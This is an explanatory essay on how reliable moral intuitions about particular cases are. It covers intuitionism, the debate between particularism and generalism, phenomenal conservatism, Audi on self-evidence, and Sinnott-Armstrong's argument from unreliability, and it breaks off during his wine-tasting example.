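# How reliable are moral intuitions about particular cases, and what does disagreement show?

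## What does it mean to rely on moral intuition alone?

Someone has a moral intuition when an act seems right or wrong to her as she considers the case, without her inferring this from anything else. Philosophers constantly use such intuitions to test theories. They describe a case, ask how it strikes the reader, and count the answer for or against a theory. Other people use intuitions too, probably more than they realise. Killoren (2010), in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, cites psychological research, notably Jonathan Haidt's, which suggests that people often reach a moral verdict before they begin the reasoning they later give for it. Moral epistemology, the study of whether anyone can know or reasonably believe moral claims, includes the question of how much weight these verdicts deserve. This question is hardest for a person who relies on intuition alone, because she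 decides each case by how it strikes her and applies no general rules.

Bedke's 2026 entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intuitionism in Ethics*, traces the appeal to intuition in British philosophy from Samuel Clarke in the early eighteenth century to W. D. Ross in the twentieth. These writers thought some moral truths were self-evident, so that a person who understands them properly needs no further argument for believing them. Ross thought this was true of seven general duties, such as keeping promises, but not of the verdict when duties conflict. H. A. Prichard thought a person can grasp a particular obligation as directly as she grasps that a three-sided figure has three angles. Some members of the tradition also claimed that intuitions come from a special organ of moral perception and that they cannot be mistaken. McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, says these two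 claims did much to discredit the tradition. The definition above implies neither claim, and it allows that an act can seem wrong but be permissible.

### Seemings, beliefs and feelings

Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state an intuition is. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defines it as an immediate belief, and McMahan similarly as a moral judgment that does not result from inference. Killoren prefers to call it a seeming, because people can doubt their own intuitions. A twig in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. In Bedke's moral counterpart, an act consequentialist believes that the right act is whichever has the best outcome, so she accepts that a surgeon may kill a healthy, unwilling patient if his organs will save five others. The killing may still seem wrong to her. If intuitions are seemings, she has an intuition against the killing and overrides it,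 but if they are beliefs, she has no such intuition.

How we define moral intuition affects how we describe a disagreement. Two people who give opposite verdicts may have started from the same intuition, which one accepted and the other argued herself out of. It helps to have a separate term, intuitive judgment, for a moral belief based on a moral intuition. A person who always believes what she intuits forms an intuitive judgment whenever she has a moral intuition.

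In *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, Musschenga (2010) attributes to Robert Audi and Russ Shafer-Landau another definition, on which an intuition is the understanding of a self-evident truth. Musschenga agrees with Bedke's objection that this definition requires an intuition to be true to count as one. It would also be pointless, on this definition, to ask how often intuitions are true.

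An intuition need not be quick. Haidt, as Musschenga quotes him, defines moral intuition as the sudden appearance of a moral judgment in consciousness, along with a feeling of liking or disliking. McMahan allows that it may take much longer. He compares a complicated case to a complicated work of art. A viewer may have to examine the details at length before she can judge the whole, though she does not infer her judgment from them. Quick reactions are also not always intuitions. Fast, automatic thinking, which psychologists call System 1, probably also produces hunches and impulses in which, as Bedke notes, nothing seems true to the person. Someone who snaps "no" at a request late in the evening may have no sense that granting it would be wrong.

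Philosophers disagree about how moral intuitions relate to emotion. Killoren reports that the sight of open-heart surgery disgusts him but gives him no intuition that the surgeon is doing anything wrong. A strong aversion can therefore occur without an intuition, but intuitions may still contain emotion. Antti Kauppinen argues that some emotions present an act in moral terms, as indignation presents it as unjust, and that this explains why moral intuitions have a felt quality and move people to act. Most of those who define intuitions as seemings call them intellectual instead. Bedke allows for both kinds. It hardly takes emotion to find that if *a* is better than *b*, and *b* better than *c*, then *a* is better than *c*, but feeling may well play a part when a violent crime strikes someone as wrong. We can ask whether intuitions are reliable without settling this disagreement, since emotional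 and intellectual seemings can both be true or false.

### A judge with principles and a judge without

Suppose two people judge an act from an example of McMahan's, in which someone tortures a cat for fun. The first holds a moral principle, which is a general statement that acts of a certain kind are right or wrong, or that a certain feature always counts for or against an act. Her principle is that it is wrong to cause suffering without a justifying reason. She notes that the cat suffers and that amusement does not justify this, and she concludes that the act is wrong. The second person considers the same facts, and the act simply seems wrong to her. She believes that it is wrong, and she may have no principle to offer if asked why.

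Both judges need to get the non-moral facts right. A critic can challenge the first judge's principle by finding a case where it gives an absurd result, and can use it to work out what she ought to say about boiling a lobster alive. The critic can't test the second judge's verdict on the cat in the same way, or work out from it what the judge should say about other cases.

A moral principle can itself be an intuition if it seems true without inference. McMahan says the belief that killing a person is generally wrong is an intuition for someone who finds it immediately compelling, but not for someone who generalised it from many cases or deduced it from what God prohibits. The person who relies on intuition alone, however, uses only her intuitions about particular acts. Particularists, who hold that sound moral judgment does not depend on a stock of true moral principles, think she may judge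 well this way.

A person who relies on moral intuition alone gives up the usual check on her judgments about particular cases, which is reflective equilibrium. John Rawls described this method in 1971, and it is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A person who uses it adjusts her principles and her judgments about cases until they agree. She starts from considered judgments, those she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls would let her discard any she makes with hesitation. She then looks for principles that imply and explain the remaining judgments. The fit is poor at first, and where a principle and a judgment conflict, she can amend the principle or, if it explains a great deal elsewhere, give up the judgment. In the wide version, which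 Rawls favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics.

The cat example shows how this might go. The principle about suffering may at first appear to imply that a painful vaccination is wrong, but the vaccination has a justifying reason, so the judge can keep the principle. Then it appears to imply that she is wrong to buy cheap meat every week, which had never seemed wrong to her. She now has to qualify the principle or change her mind about the meat. McMahan values the search for coherence partly because it helps people find which of their beliefs come from self-interest, faulty reasoning or a failure of imagination.

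The second judge does not face this difficulty. Torturing the cat seems wrong to her, buying the meat does not, and since no principle connects the cases, she has nothing to reconcile. McMahan asks why people should not be content to judge case by case like this. Part of his answer is that people have no intuition about many problems, or only weak, conflicting or suspect ones, and the second judge has no way to reason about these from the cases she finds clear. She can still take the opening step of declining to judge when she is angry, badly informed or likely to profit from the verdict.

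### Reasons about the act and reasons about the judge

Such a precaution involves a different kind of reason from the cat's pain. The pain is a first-order reason, which bears on whether the act is right or wrong, while the judge's anger is a second-order reason, which bears on whether she is likely to be correct about the act. Suppose a manager is considering whether it would be wrong to dismiss an employee whose departure would clear the way for her promotion. His years of good work are a first-order reason against dismissing him. Her promotion has no bearing on what he deserves, but it gives everyone, including her, some reason to mistrust her impression if the dismissal strikes her as fair.

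Second-order reasons matter especially for someone who judges without principles, because she soon runs out of first-order arguments. She can point to the cat's pain, but if the other person sees it and is unmoved, she has no general premise she could use to show him that he is mistaken. They can still discuss whether her judgment deserves trust.

The two kinds of reason are easy to confuse. Killoren considers someone who argues that defenders of slavery must be poor moral judges, since slavery is obviously wrong. This person uses the disputed first-order verdict as evidence about the judges. Evidence from the defenders' judgments on unrelated questions would avoid this, but Killoren doubts that disagreements over those questions would show which side judges worse.

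A second-order reason bears on reliability, which is the share of true judgments among those a person or method gives on a kind of question. If someone judges 200 cases of one kind and gets 150 right, her reliability on that kind of question is 0.75. Her reliability on other kinds may be quite different. Killoren observes that good eyesight helps a person to recognise a face but doesn't help her with mathematics. Someone may likewise be good at judging when a promise binds but bad at judging what she owes to strangers. Killoren offers no full criterion for when two questions are alike in the relevant way. He thinks the answer is often clear, but he expects hard cases.

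Whatever justification requires, a person can judge reliably without being able to show that she does. In an example reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, David Copp points out that ordinary people recognise dollar bills very well with little understanding of the economic and political conditions that make something a dollar bill. He thinks this reliability is enough to justify their beliefs about dollar bills, and that a comparable moral sensitivity would justify moral beliefs. Other philosophers think a person's belief is justified only if she has her grounds in mind, or can at least find them by reflection.

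A bank can prove whether a dollar bill is genuine, but moral judgments are harder to test. Musschenga explains why, using an experiment by the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis. Participants read 48 pieces of information about four apartments in Amsterdam and then evaluated them. One apartment had mostly good features and another mostly bad ones, so Dijksterhuis could check the participants' evaluations. Only those he had distracted for a while before they answered preferred the better apartment. Some moral questions allow a similar test. If doctors agree that a donor heart should go to the patient who needs it most, they can compare an intuitive choice with measures of need. But people do not agree on the criteria for questions such as the genetic modification of animals to produce medicines, and Musschenga concludes that no one can determine afterwards whether an intuitive judgment on such a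 question was better than a reasoned one.

### Jeb, Matt and the coin

Killoren therefore asks for much less than a measured success rate. He imagines two men who are each deciding whether to do some act A, and who want only to do what is morally right. Jeb considers the non-moral facts about A and its circumstances. In light of them, A seems right to him, so he does it. Matt decides that heads means right and tails means wrong, then tosses a coin. It lands heads, so he does A too. Killoren asks whether there are good reasons to think that Jeb's way of deciding is no better than Matt's.

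On a question with two possible answers, a fair coin is right half the time, whatever the facts. If a share *r* of the acts in question are right, the coin classifies half of these and half of the others correctly, so its score is *r*/2 + (1 − *r*)/2 = 1/2. A method that was right only 30% of the time would be more useful, since anyone who knew its record could reverse its answers and be right 70% of the time. But a score above one half doesn't by itself prove moral insight, because if nine acts in ten are permissible, a person who approves of everything scores 0.9. The comparison with the coin is most informative where right and wrong acts are about equally common.

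Killoren acknowledges that his question is also one-sided. Good reasons to rank Jeb level with Matt would be disastrous for everyone who relies on intuition, but the absence of such reasons would not show that there are good reasons to rank Jeb higher.

The traditional question in moral epistemology is whether Jeb is justified in *believing* that A is right. Killoren sets a lower standard, which is whether Jeb is justified in *acting as if* A is right. He illustrates the difference with a second coin, which lands heads 50.1% of the time. Someone who knows this is probably not justified in believing that the next toss will come up heads. But unless she is averse to risk, she ought to bet on heads, because at even odds she gains on average a fifth of a cent for each dollar she stakes (0.501 − 0.499 = 0.002). Jeb, too, has to act one way or the other, and if his intuition is even slightly more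 reliable than a fair coin, following it gives him a better chance of acting rightly than tossing one.

This reasoning suits Jeb because his only goal is to act rightly, so he counts every error equally. Many people think some errors are worse than others. Someone who thinks doing a wrongful act is ten times as bad as failing to do a rightful one should act only if the probability *p* that the act is right is greater than 10(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above about 0.91. If her intuition about a grave act is only slightly more reliable than a coin flip, she has good reason not to act.

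Killoren assumes throughout that moral truth does not depend on the intuition, so A could seem right to Jeb without being right. A second assumption, which Killoren calls No Alternatives, is that intuition is the only source of information about morality. If there were a better source, Jeb might have to defer to it even if his intuition were more reliable than a coin flip, and regular conflicts between the two could be strong evidence that his intuition was worthless. Without another source, if intuition were no better than a coin flip, reasoning from principles would be no better either, and no one would know what they ought to do.

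No Alternatives is the more disputable of the two. Killoren believes it but does not defend it. According to McMahan, Hobbes and Kant start from a conception of the nature of morality and think it determines how we should judge particular cases, with no need to consult intuitions about them first. McMahan answers that no moral theory has credentials like those of the best scientific theories, and that philosophers do not even agree on what would justify one. This is a fair reason to doubt that anyone now has a better source than intuition, but it falls well short of showing that none exists.

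The question has a point only because of the first assumption. If A were right because it seemed right to Jeb, all his intuitions would be true by definition, and the coin could not be as reliable. A more moderate view makes moral truth relative to a culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* explains that, on this view, a person who says that women must veil their faces in public and a foreigner who denies it may each be saying something true about their own culture. G. E. Moore thought this a fatal objection to the view, since he took it to be obvious that such people really do contradict each other. If the view were correct, their dispute would give neither of them any reason for doubt, and Jeb could be wrong only about what his own culture accepts, which others could check by studying its customs. Charles Stevenson held that moral claims express attitudes.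 If they do only that, and are neither true nor false, nobody can measure what share of moral judgments is true.

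## Can someone judge particular cases well without moral principles?

If moral truth does not depend on how acts strike people, a reliable judge must have some way of responding to it. A judge who has true principles, knows the facts, and reasons correctly will reach true verdicts. That explanation is not available for a judge without principles. Generalists, who hold that sound moral judgment depends on true moral principles, doubt that she could often be right. Particularists think she could, and Jonathan Dancy has done more than anyone else to work out how.

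### Reasons that change direction

Dancy starts from holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. Suppose a man selling his car falsely tells the buyer that it has never been in an accident. The fact that he is lying counts against what he says. That evening he plays a bluffing game whose rules allow lying, and he tells his friends that his weak hand is strong. According to the holist, the fact that he is lying no longer counts against what he says, and it may even count in favour, because bluffing makes the game more exciting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* uses a game of this kind to illustrate holism.

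Ross accepted that one reason can outweigh another, but holists also claim that a reason can change direction. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, imagines stealing someone's change because there is no other way to call an ambulance. He thinks the theft is right but that stealing still counts against it. He also observes that an outweighed reason still matters afterwards, so a person who rightly breaks a promise in an emergency owes an apology. The bluffer seems to owe his friends nothing, which is some evidence that his lie was never a reason against bluffing. Atomists, who deny that reasons change direction, can reply that the lie does count against the bluff and that everyone's harmless pleasure outweighs it, but they then have to explain why nobody expects an apology.

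Holists also distinguish reasons from the conditions that affect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The fact that the remark is funny may be a reason to make it, but only if the audience will appreciate it, so a receptive audience is an enabler. If the remark is also offensive, the fact that it is funny may no longer be a reason to make it, and the offensiveness is then a disabler. A gloomy mood that needs lifting may make the reason stronger.

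Atomists often answer such examples by describing the reason more fully. Pleasure seems to count in favour of some acts and against others, as when people enjoy watching a hanging. Hooker suggests that pleasure always counts in favour unless it is sadistic, in which case it always counts against. But Cullity and Holton (2002) point out in *Particularism and Moral Theory* that sadism is unlikely to be the only exception. People can enjoy destruction that harms nobody, or enjoy watching harm without wishing anyone ill. The only short way to cover all the exceptions may be to say that *innocuous* enjoyment is a reason, but deciding which enjoyments are innocuous takes moral judgment.

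Even if holism is true, there may still be moral principles. The car seller's two lies fit the principle that lying counts against a statement except in a game whose players have all agreed to allow it. Anyone who accepts this principle is a holist about lying, since she thinks lying matters in one case and not in the other. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two critics of particularism, find the same structure in Kant. On their reading, the happiness an act would bring counts in its favour when the act is consistent with Kant's supreme principle, the categorical imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing. Cullity and Holton treat holism and the denial of principles as logically independent, and they find philosophers who accept each without the other. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz deny that a finite set of exceptionless principles can yield moral verdicts, but they also deny that reasons change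 direction. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith believe in principles and are prepared to accept that reasons change direction.

A particularist needs a further claim to get from holism to the absence of principles. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, calls this claim the uncodifiability thesis, which says that no one can give a finite list of the exceptions to moral principles. For example, killing is wrong except in self-defence, but killing in self-defence is wrong if the defender overreacts, and so on. The exceptions may never end, but finding two or three does not show this. Dancy argues instead that if holism is true, any principle that happened to hold would be a "cosmic accident". Generalists reply that this depends on what moral properties are. If being good were simply being a pleasure without malice, it would be no accident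 that pleasure is good except when it is malicious.

This dispute matters less than it may seem for a person who judges by intuition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone may just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even though grammar has rules. Most native speakers can do this, though few could state the rules. Likewise, there could be true moral principles that a good judge of particular cases does not know. Particularists could still be right that she judges without using principles.

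### Judgment as a trained skill

In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Dancy describes the reliable judge as someone who judges correctly case by case. She needs a broad range of sensitivities, so that she notices every relevant feature and does not mistake its relevance. John McDowell similarly thinks a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to situations that call for kindness, which he compares to perception. Suppose a recently divorced man jokes about his marriage at dinner. A kind guest hears that the joke is forced and changes the subject. She has learned to notice such things from her upbringing and many other dinners, and does not have to deduce what to do from a rule about divorced people.

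The comparison with perception can be misleading. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, argues that looking closely at a case cannot be enough, since a person who had never learned to think in terms of reasons would not recognise one however hard she looked. In his later work Dancy accordingly says that people discern reasons by judgment, not by the senses. He compares this with judging similarity. Suppose two architects each designed a house and a block of flats. A person could inspect all four buildings and list every resemblance without settling whether the two houses are more alike than the two blocks, because some resemblances are more telling than others. Dancy thinks that there is no method for deciding which ones are, but that people can still know the answer.

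Smith cites Gareth Evans, who held that one thing is objectively more like another if it strikes people that way. If rightness were like similarity in this respect too, moral truth would depend on people's reactions, and Killoren's assumption that moral truth is independent of intuition would need revising.

Dancy gives principles a modest role as reminders of how a feature can matter. Someone who has seen lies ruin several friendships may keep "lying is wrong" in mind so that she asks whether a lie matters in the case before her. She can also compare the case with similar ones, but she does not treat the principle or the earlier cases as decisive. Dancy thinks people make many bad decisions by trying to be consistent with what they said before, as when someone insists on a plainly unjust decision because he once made a similar one.

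Generalists worry more about special pleading, in which people interpret their duties to suit themselves without realising it. A person who adopts a principle before she has anything to gain from breaking it may find it harder to make an exception for herself later. Dancy's remedy is for her to look again, as hard as she can, at whether her case differs from other people's. Generalists find this unrealistic, and some evidence supports them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to research comparing rules with expert judgment in other fields, much of which suggests that the rules do better. But the analysis it cites concerns clinical prediction, where researchers can fit a rule to known outcomes and then count its errors, and nobody has a comparable record of moral outcomes from which to derive moral rules.

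### The checklist and the motorcyclist

In *Principled Ethics* (2006), McKeever and Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument but claim that principles still best explain practical wisdom, the ability to gain moral knowledge in a wide range of situations. As Leibowitz describes their model in *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014), a wise person already knows every kind of feature that can be a moral reason. When she considers an act, she goes through the list of these features to see which are present. She then goes through a list of enablers and disablers to see which of these reasons are active, and another list of features that strengthen or weaken reasons. Finally, she finds an exceptionless principle for how reasons of these weights balance out, and deduces whether the act is right or wrong.

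To support the model, McKeever and Ridge imagine Wanda, a wise person who visits an entirely alien culture. They think that if she knew all the non-moral facts about it, she should be able to tell which of its practices were wrong. The checklist explains how, because it contains all the moral knowledge she needs and she brings it with her. If she had only a sensitivity acquired at home, it is less clear why it should work in a culture so different.

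Leibowitz replies that people who are not wise lack the complete list. Either they have no moral knowledge except what others tell them, which is hard to believe, or they acquire it in some other way. If so, wise people may simply be better at acquiring it that way. He adds that a person can know an act is dangerous without knowing in advance everything that can make an act dangerous.

A skill can also extend to unfamiliar cases. Leibowitz gives the example of a skilled off-road motorcyclist who learned to ride on certain kinds of terrain. She will have no difficulty on slightly different ground, and on very strange ground she should do better than a novice and perhaps learn faster. Wanda might likewise need practice in the alien culture as well as facts about it. Leibowitz asks us to suppose that she had a computer that gave the position and properties of every particle there. She probably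 could not use it to work out which acts were right. He then imagines Wendy, who judges as well as Wanda in familiar and fairly similar surroundings but cannot form any moral judgments in radically alien ones. Many people would still call Wendy wise. If she is, particularists may need to explain only her abilities, not Wanda's.

A generalist could claim instead that wise people grasp the principles only implicitly, much as a person who reasons well grasps the rule that "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*" together imply "*q*" without using it as an extra premise. But Leibowitz points out that McKeever and Ridge themselves say the wise person can articulate all the potential reasons. He also doubts that philosophers can discover unconscious mental processes just by reflecting on what wisdom is. Even if the claim were true, a judge who relied on intuition could go on judging acts by how they struck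 her, and she still could not state the principles.

McKeever and Ridge's second argument begins with the point that whether a particular act is right depends on facts people discover by observation, such as how much pleasure it brings. Yet observation alone seems unable to reveal whether the act is right. With principles, a person could observe that an act has a certain feature, know *a priori* (without relying on observation) that all acts with this feature are wrong, and conclude that the act is wrong. Dancy has to say instead that people know facts about particular acts *a priori* even though those facts could have been otherwise, and Leibowitz agrees with Dancy's critics that this is hard to accept. He suggests that the *a priori* part might be a generalisation that tolerates exceptions. "Tigers have tails" is true although some tigers have lost theirs, and "lying counts against an act"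 may be true in the same way. No one can deduce a verdict from such a statement, but Leibowitz notes that McKeever and Ridge have not identified any exceptionless principles from which people could deduce one either. Still, a particularist who accepts his suggestion concedes more general moral knowledge than Dancy's reminders require.

Leibowitz's own account starts with a more ordinary kind of knowledge, such as John's knowledge that Jim is distressed. John may know this because he noticed that Jim was restless, or because he knows that Jim has had bad news. Neither fact guarantees that Jim is distressed, and John needs no exceptionless law about distress. We can explain in the same way how Jane knows that an act is right. Perhaps she examined the situation carefully and has been in one like it before, or perhaps she knows that the act is compassionate. In the second case, what she knows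 also explains why the act is right. In Leibowitz's example, a donation to a worthy cause may be right because it is neither stingy nor extravagant, and Jane may know that it is right by seeing this, even though many acts that are neither stingy nor extravagant are wrong.

He admits that these explanations do not show how Jane gains her knowledge. They also assume that she has it, which a sceptic would dispute. But they remove one reason for thinking that she must have used a principle, since we accept equally incomplete explanations of how people know one another's feelings.

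### Learning what "right" means

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that without principles no one could learn moral words. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, their argument starts from the claim that two worlds alike in every natural respect must also be alike morally. For every right act, then, there is some set of natural features that makes it right, but there may be infinitely many such sets. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts. They could not do this, the argument goes, unless the sets shared a pattern that a learner could pick up. Since people do use the word competently, there must be such a pattern, and a statement of it would be a moral principle.

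Dancy answers that people can learn a word from typical examples. According to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory, a child learns "bird" by picking up typical features, such as flying and having feathers. A penguin can't fly, but it has enough of the other features to count as a bird. "Right" may work similarly. Saving a drowning child would be a typical right act, and a killing that is right in unusual circumstances would be an untypical one.

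"Right" may not be enough like "bird" for this to work. The example also gives radical particularists less support than they would like, because birds do have something in common, their ancestry. But children learn the word without knowing about that ancestry. Prototype theory therefore gives us reason to think that a person can use a concept well without knowing what unites the things it applies to, even if something does. A judge without principles needs no more than this, but Dancy would need a further argument to show that there are no principles.

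### Patty, Gerry and the harvest

Hooker objects that people without principles are hard to trust. He imagines that you can make a deal with one of two neighbours. You will help with the neighbour's harvest this week, and the neighbour promises to help with yours next month. Without help, you would each go bankrupt. Neither the law nor fear for their reputation will make these neighbours keep their word. You know only what their moral outlooks are and that they live by them.

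Gerry is a generalist like Ross. He thinks a promise always counts in favour of doing what he promised, unless someone forced or defrauded him into making it or he promised to do something immoral. He would break his promise to you to save a relative's life or limb, but not to spend the week working for Oxfam. You don't know exactly how much danger the relative would have to be in, but a one-in-a-million risk would be too little and a one-in-two risk would be enough. Patty is a particularist. She thinks almost any fact could take away her promise's moral force, and she has no general account of which facts would. Hooker concludes that you should choose Gerry over Patty.

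Dancy replies that people can judge case by case and still be predictable. Hooker grants that some close friends of his call themselves particularists and are perfectly dependable, but he suspects that they follow principles they think they have rejected. Particularists could fairly object that if he explains every dependable particularist this way, none can count as evidence for Dancy. The comparison with Gerry is also closer than it looks, because many generalists now defend principles with qualifications that take judgment to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that careful empirical research would help settle who is easier to predict.

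Such research could not show who judges better. Hooker himself says that someone who never broke a promise for any reason would be the most trustworthy person and would sometimes act wrongly. Patty may be a better judge than Gerry, but you can't know this, because you have learned how she decides but not how well. If you also knew that she was good at recognising when a promise binds, and this was an ordinary promise, you could expect her to keep it.

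We are often in the same position with our own judgments. Everyone can see when a motorcyclist lacks skill, because he soon falls off. But someone with poor moral judgment may look at each case as carefully as Jane does and have just as much experience, and acts may seem just as clearly right or wrong to her. If she grew up among people who ignored the suffering of servants, practice may only have made her quicker to overlook it. Generalists also need some reason to think their principles are true, but they can at least state them for others to examine. The skill account explains how Jeb could do better than Matt's coin, but it gives no reason to think that Jeb has the skill. Any test of that would have to avoid assuming that his verdicts are correct.

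## Does a judge need a reason to trust her own intuitions?

Act A seems right to Jeb, so he believes that it is right, but he has no test results or anything else to show that his impression deserves trust. Killoren asked only whether Jeb may act on the impression. Whether he may also believe that A is right depends on whether he needs a reason to trust the impression or only needs to have no reason to doubt it. Some philosophers think he may believe what seems true to him until he has a reason to doubt it. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that adults who know how often people go wrong about morality already have such a reason, and that they need some confirmation before they are justified in any moral belief.

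### Trust by default

Michael Huemer defends default trust with a principle he calls phenomenal conservatism. As Bedke states it, if something seems true to you and you believe it for that reason, you have some justification for your belief, though further information can take that justification away. The principle applies to every kind of seeming, including memory. If you seem to remember locking the car, you have some justification for believing that you locked it, even if you have never checked how often such memories are correct. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) treats moral intuitions the same way.

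Default trust makes most sense if a seeming is not itself a belief. Believing that a wall is green is no reason to believe that it is green, but the wall's looking green is a reason, and it would be odd to ask someone to justify its looking green to her. An earlier encyclopedia entry, since replaced by Bedke's, applies this to moral seemings. A person doesn't reach a seeming by reasoning, so we can't ask her for the argument that led her to it.

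Without default trust, you could rely on a source of belief only after establishing that it is reliable, which threatens a regress. To check your memory, you might compare what you remember about the car with a month of camera recordings, but you would be relying on your eyes to watch them. An optician could test your eyes, but you would then be relying on your hearing and on her honesty. You would have to keep checking sources forever, return to one you have not yet shown to be reliable, or trust one without checking it. Schwind (2019), in *Do Psychological Defeaters Undermine Foundationalism in Moral Epistemology?*, quotes William Alston's remark that unless people are justified in many beliefs they have not argued for, they can justifiably believe very little.

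To check whether her moral intuitions are reliable, a judge has to compare them with the moral truth, which she must already know. If intuition is the only source of information about morality, she can only consult her intuitions again. Huemer quotes Sharon Street, who compares moral reflection that begins from corrupted judgments to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

The regress shows that people must trust something they have not certified, but that need not include moral intuition. Someone could trust her senses, memory and reasoning by default and still demand evidence for moral intuition, as many people would for a fortune-teller's visions. Huemer's principle rules this out unless she has a reason to doubt moral intuition in particular. A critic can therefore reject the principle, or accept it and look for such a reason.

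One objection to the principle is that it justifies beliefs too easily. Bedke points out that even if a demon were deceiving us about everything, the principle would justify us in believing that things are as they seem. It also gives the woman whose upbringing taught her to overlook the suffering of servants some justification for believing that she may dismiss a sick maid without pay, because that is how it seems to her. Huemer can answer that she may lose this justification once she learns how her upbringing shaped her. But until then she is as justified as someone with good judgment to whom the opposite seems true. Philosophers who want justification to be a sign of truth therefore also require the belief to come from a reliable process, and on that view the woman is not justified at all.

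### Audi on self-evidence

Robert Audi, like Clarke and Ross, holds that some moral truths are self-evident, and he rests his case on this rather than on seemings. On his account, someone who believes such a truth because she adequately understands it is justified in believing it and knows it to be true. Such truths need not be obvious. One of Audi's non-moral examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, which may sound impossible until one thinks of a woman carrying her daughter's embryo. Stratton-Lake says in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding* that Audi improved on earlier accounts by holding that adequate understanding justifies belief without compelling it. A person can therefore understand a self-evident truth and fail to believe it. She can also know it without knowing that it is self-evident, so she does not first have to check that her understanding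 is adequate.

Critics find it odd that understanding a claim could justify believing it. If you ask someone why she believes that agony is bad, you don't expect her to say "because I understand it". Understanding a claim is not normally evidence that it is true, since people understand false claims too. Audi replies that adequate understanding of a self-evident truth puts a person in touch with what makes it true. The older encyclopedia entry suggests instead that understanding only makes the claim clear, and that the belief is justified by the claim's seeming true. This would make Audi's position much more like Huemer's.

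Audi's account is less help to someone who judges only particular acts. The usual candidates for self-evidence are general, like Ross's duties, and verdicts on cases tend to depend on facts that no one learns just by understanding the verdict. Bedke cites an example from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. It is obviously wrong to encourage children to smoke, but someone who had never heard that smoking is harmful could understand this claim perfectly and not be justified in believing it. We could add the harm to the description and ask whether the verdict is then self-evident. Clarke and Prichard thought some verdicts on cases are self-evident.

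A false claim may seem self-evident, although only true claims are. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian who relied on intuition for his basic principles, proposed four tests for claims that seem self-evident. The claim should be clear and precise, still seem self-evident after careful reflection, be consistent with other such claims, and not be denied by experts. A judge who applies these tests to her own verdicts no longer trusts them by default.

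### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

Default trust lasts only until a person has a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens a belief's justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* counts experiences and beliefs as possible defeaters. Suppose again that you remember locking the car. If your neighbour tells you she has just opened its door, you have a reason to think your belief is false. If you learn instead that you took a drug that causes false memories, you learn nothing new about the door, but you can no longer rely on your memory of it. Philosophers call the second kind an undercutting defeater. For a moral belief, an undercutting defeater is a second-order reason, like the manager's hope of promotion.

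Sinnott-Armstrong argues that every informed adult has a defeater of this kind for all her moral beliefs. He cites evidence that self-interest and emotion distort moral judgment, that the wording and order of cases can change people's verdicts, that people disagree without either side having a better claim to be right, and that some moral beliefs may have disreputable social origins. *Sinnott-Armstrong’s Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism* (Hermann 2017) sets out his argument in twelve steps, which come down to the following, where B is any moral belief an informed adult holds.

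1. She is justified in believing that a large share of moral beliefs are untrue.
2. She is justified in believing that B is a moral belief.
3. If she has no justification for placing B in some class with a smaller share of errors, then she is justified in believing that B is quite likely to be untrue.
4. No one is justified in holding a belief while she is justified in thinking it quite likely to be untrue.
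5. So she is justified in holding B only if she has justification for placing it in a safer class.
6. Anyone who has justification for placing B in a safer class is thereby committed to an argument that supports B.
7. If she is justified in holding B only when she is committed to such an argument, her justification is inferential.

It follows that no informed adult is non-inferentially justified in any moral belief. She can be committed to the argument for her belief without going through it in her head, because being committed means being disposed to accept claims that support the belief. The conclusion applies only to informed people, and Sinnott-Armstrong gives children and medieval peasants as examples of uninformed ones. It could therefore apply to a mother's belief that bullying is wrong but not to her ten-year-old's.

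Sinnott-Armstrong does not conclude that all moral beliefs are unjustified. He says that someone who believes it is immoral to torture a child purely for pleasure has ample confirmation, because the belief is uncontroversial, does not reflect partiality and stays the same whatever her mood. His demand for confirmation is harder to meet for Hermann's example, the belief that a state may not build a wall to keep refugees out, since people disagree about it and few can tell where their own view came from.

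Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reports that Sinnott-Armstrong sets no exact limit on the acceptable probability of error but thinks 0.45 is too high. If Jeb has a 0.55 chance of being right, he meets Killoren's standard for action but not Sinnott-Armstrong's stricter limit.

### The Californian wine

To support the third step, Sinnott-Armstrong imagines that you buy a glass of wine in California and know that 60% of the wine sold in the state was made there. If you know nothing else about the wine, you should put the probability that it is Californian at 0.6. If you learn that it came from a shop where 99% of the wine is Italian, you should lower your estimate, and if you learn that it came from a Californian winery that sells only its own wine, you should raise it. Until you learn something like this, you should stay at 0.6, even if the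 wine in fact came from the shop that sells mostly Italian wine.

Now you taste the wine, and it strikes you as Californian, though you can't say why. This impression is meant to correspond to a moral intuition. Sinnott-Armstrong says you should raise your estimate only if you are an experienced taster.

An example shows what he has right. Suppose 60 out of 100 glasses of wine are Californian. A skilled taster recognises 80% of the Californian wines, or 48 glasses, and mistakes 30% of the others, or 12 glasses, for Californian. When a wine tastes Californian to her, she is right 48 times out of 60, or 80% of the time. An unskilled taster might call half the wines Californian wherever they came from. She would be right 30 times out of 50, or 60% of the time, which is no better than if she had called every wine Californian without tasting it.

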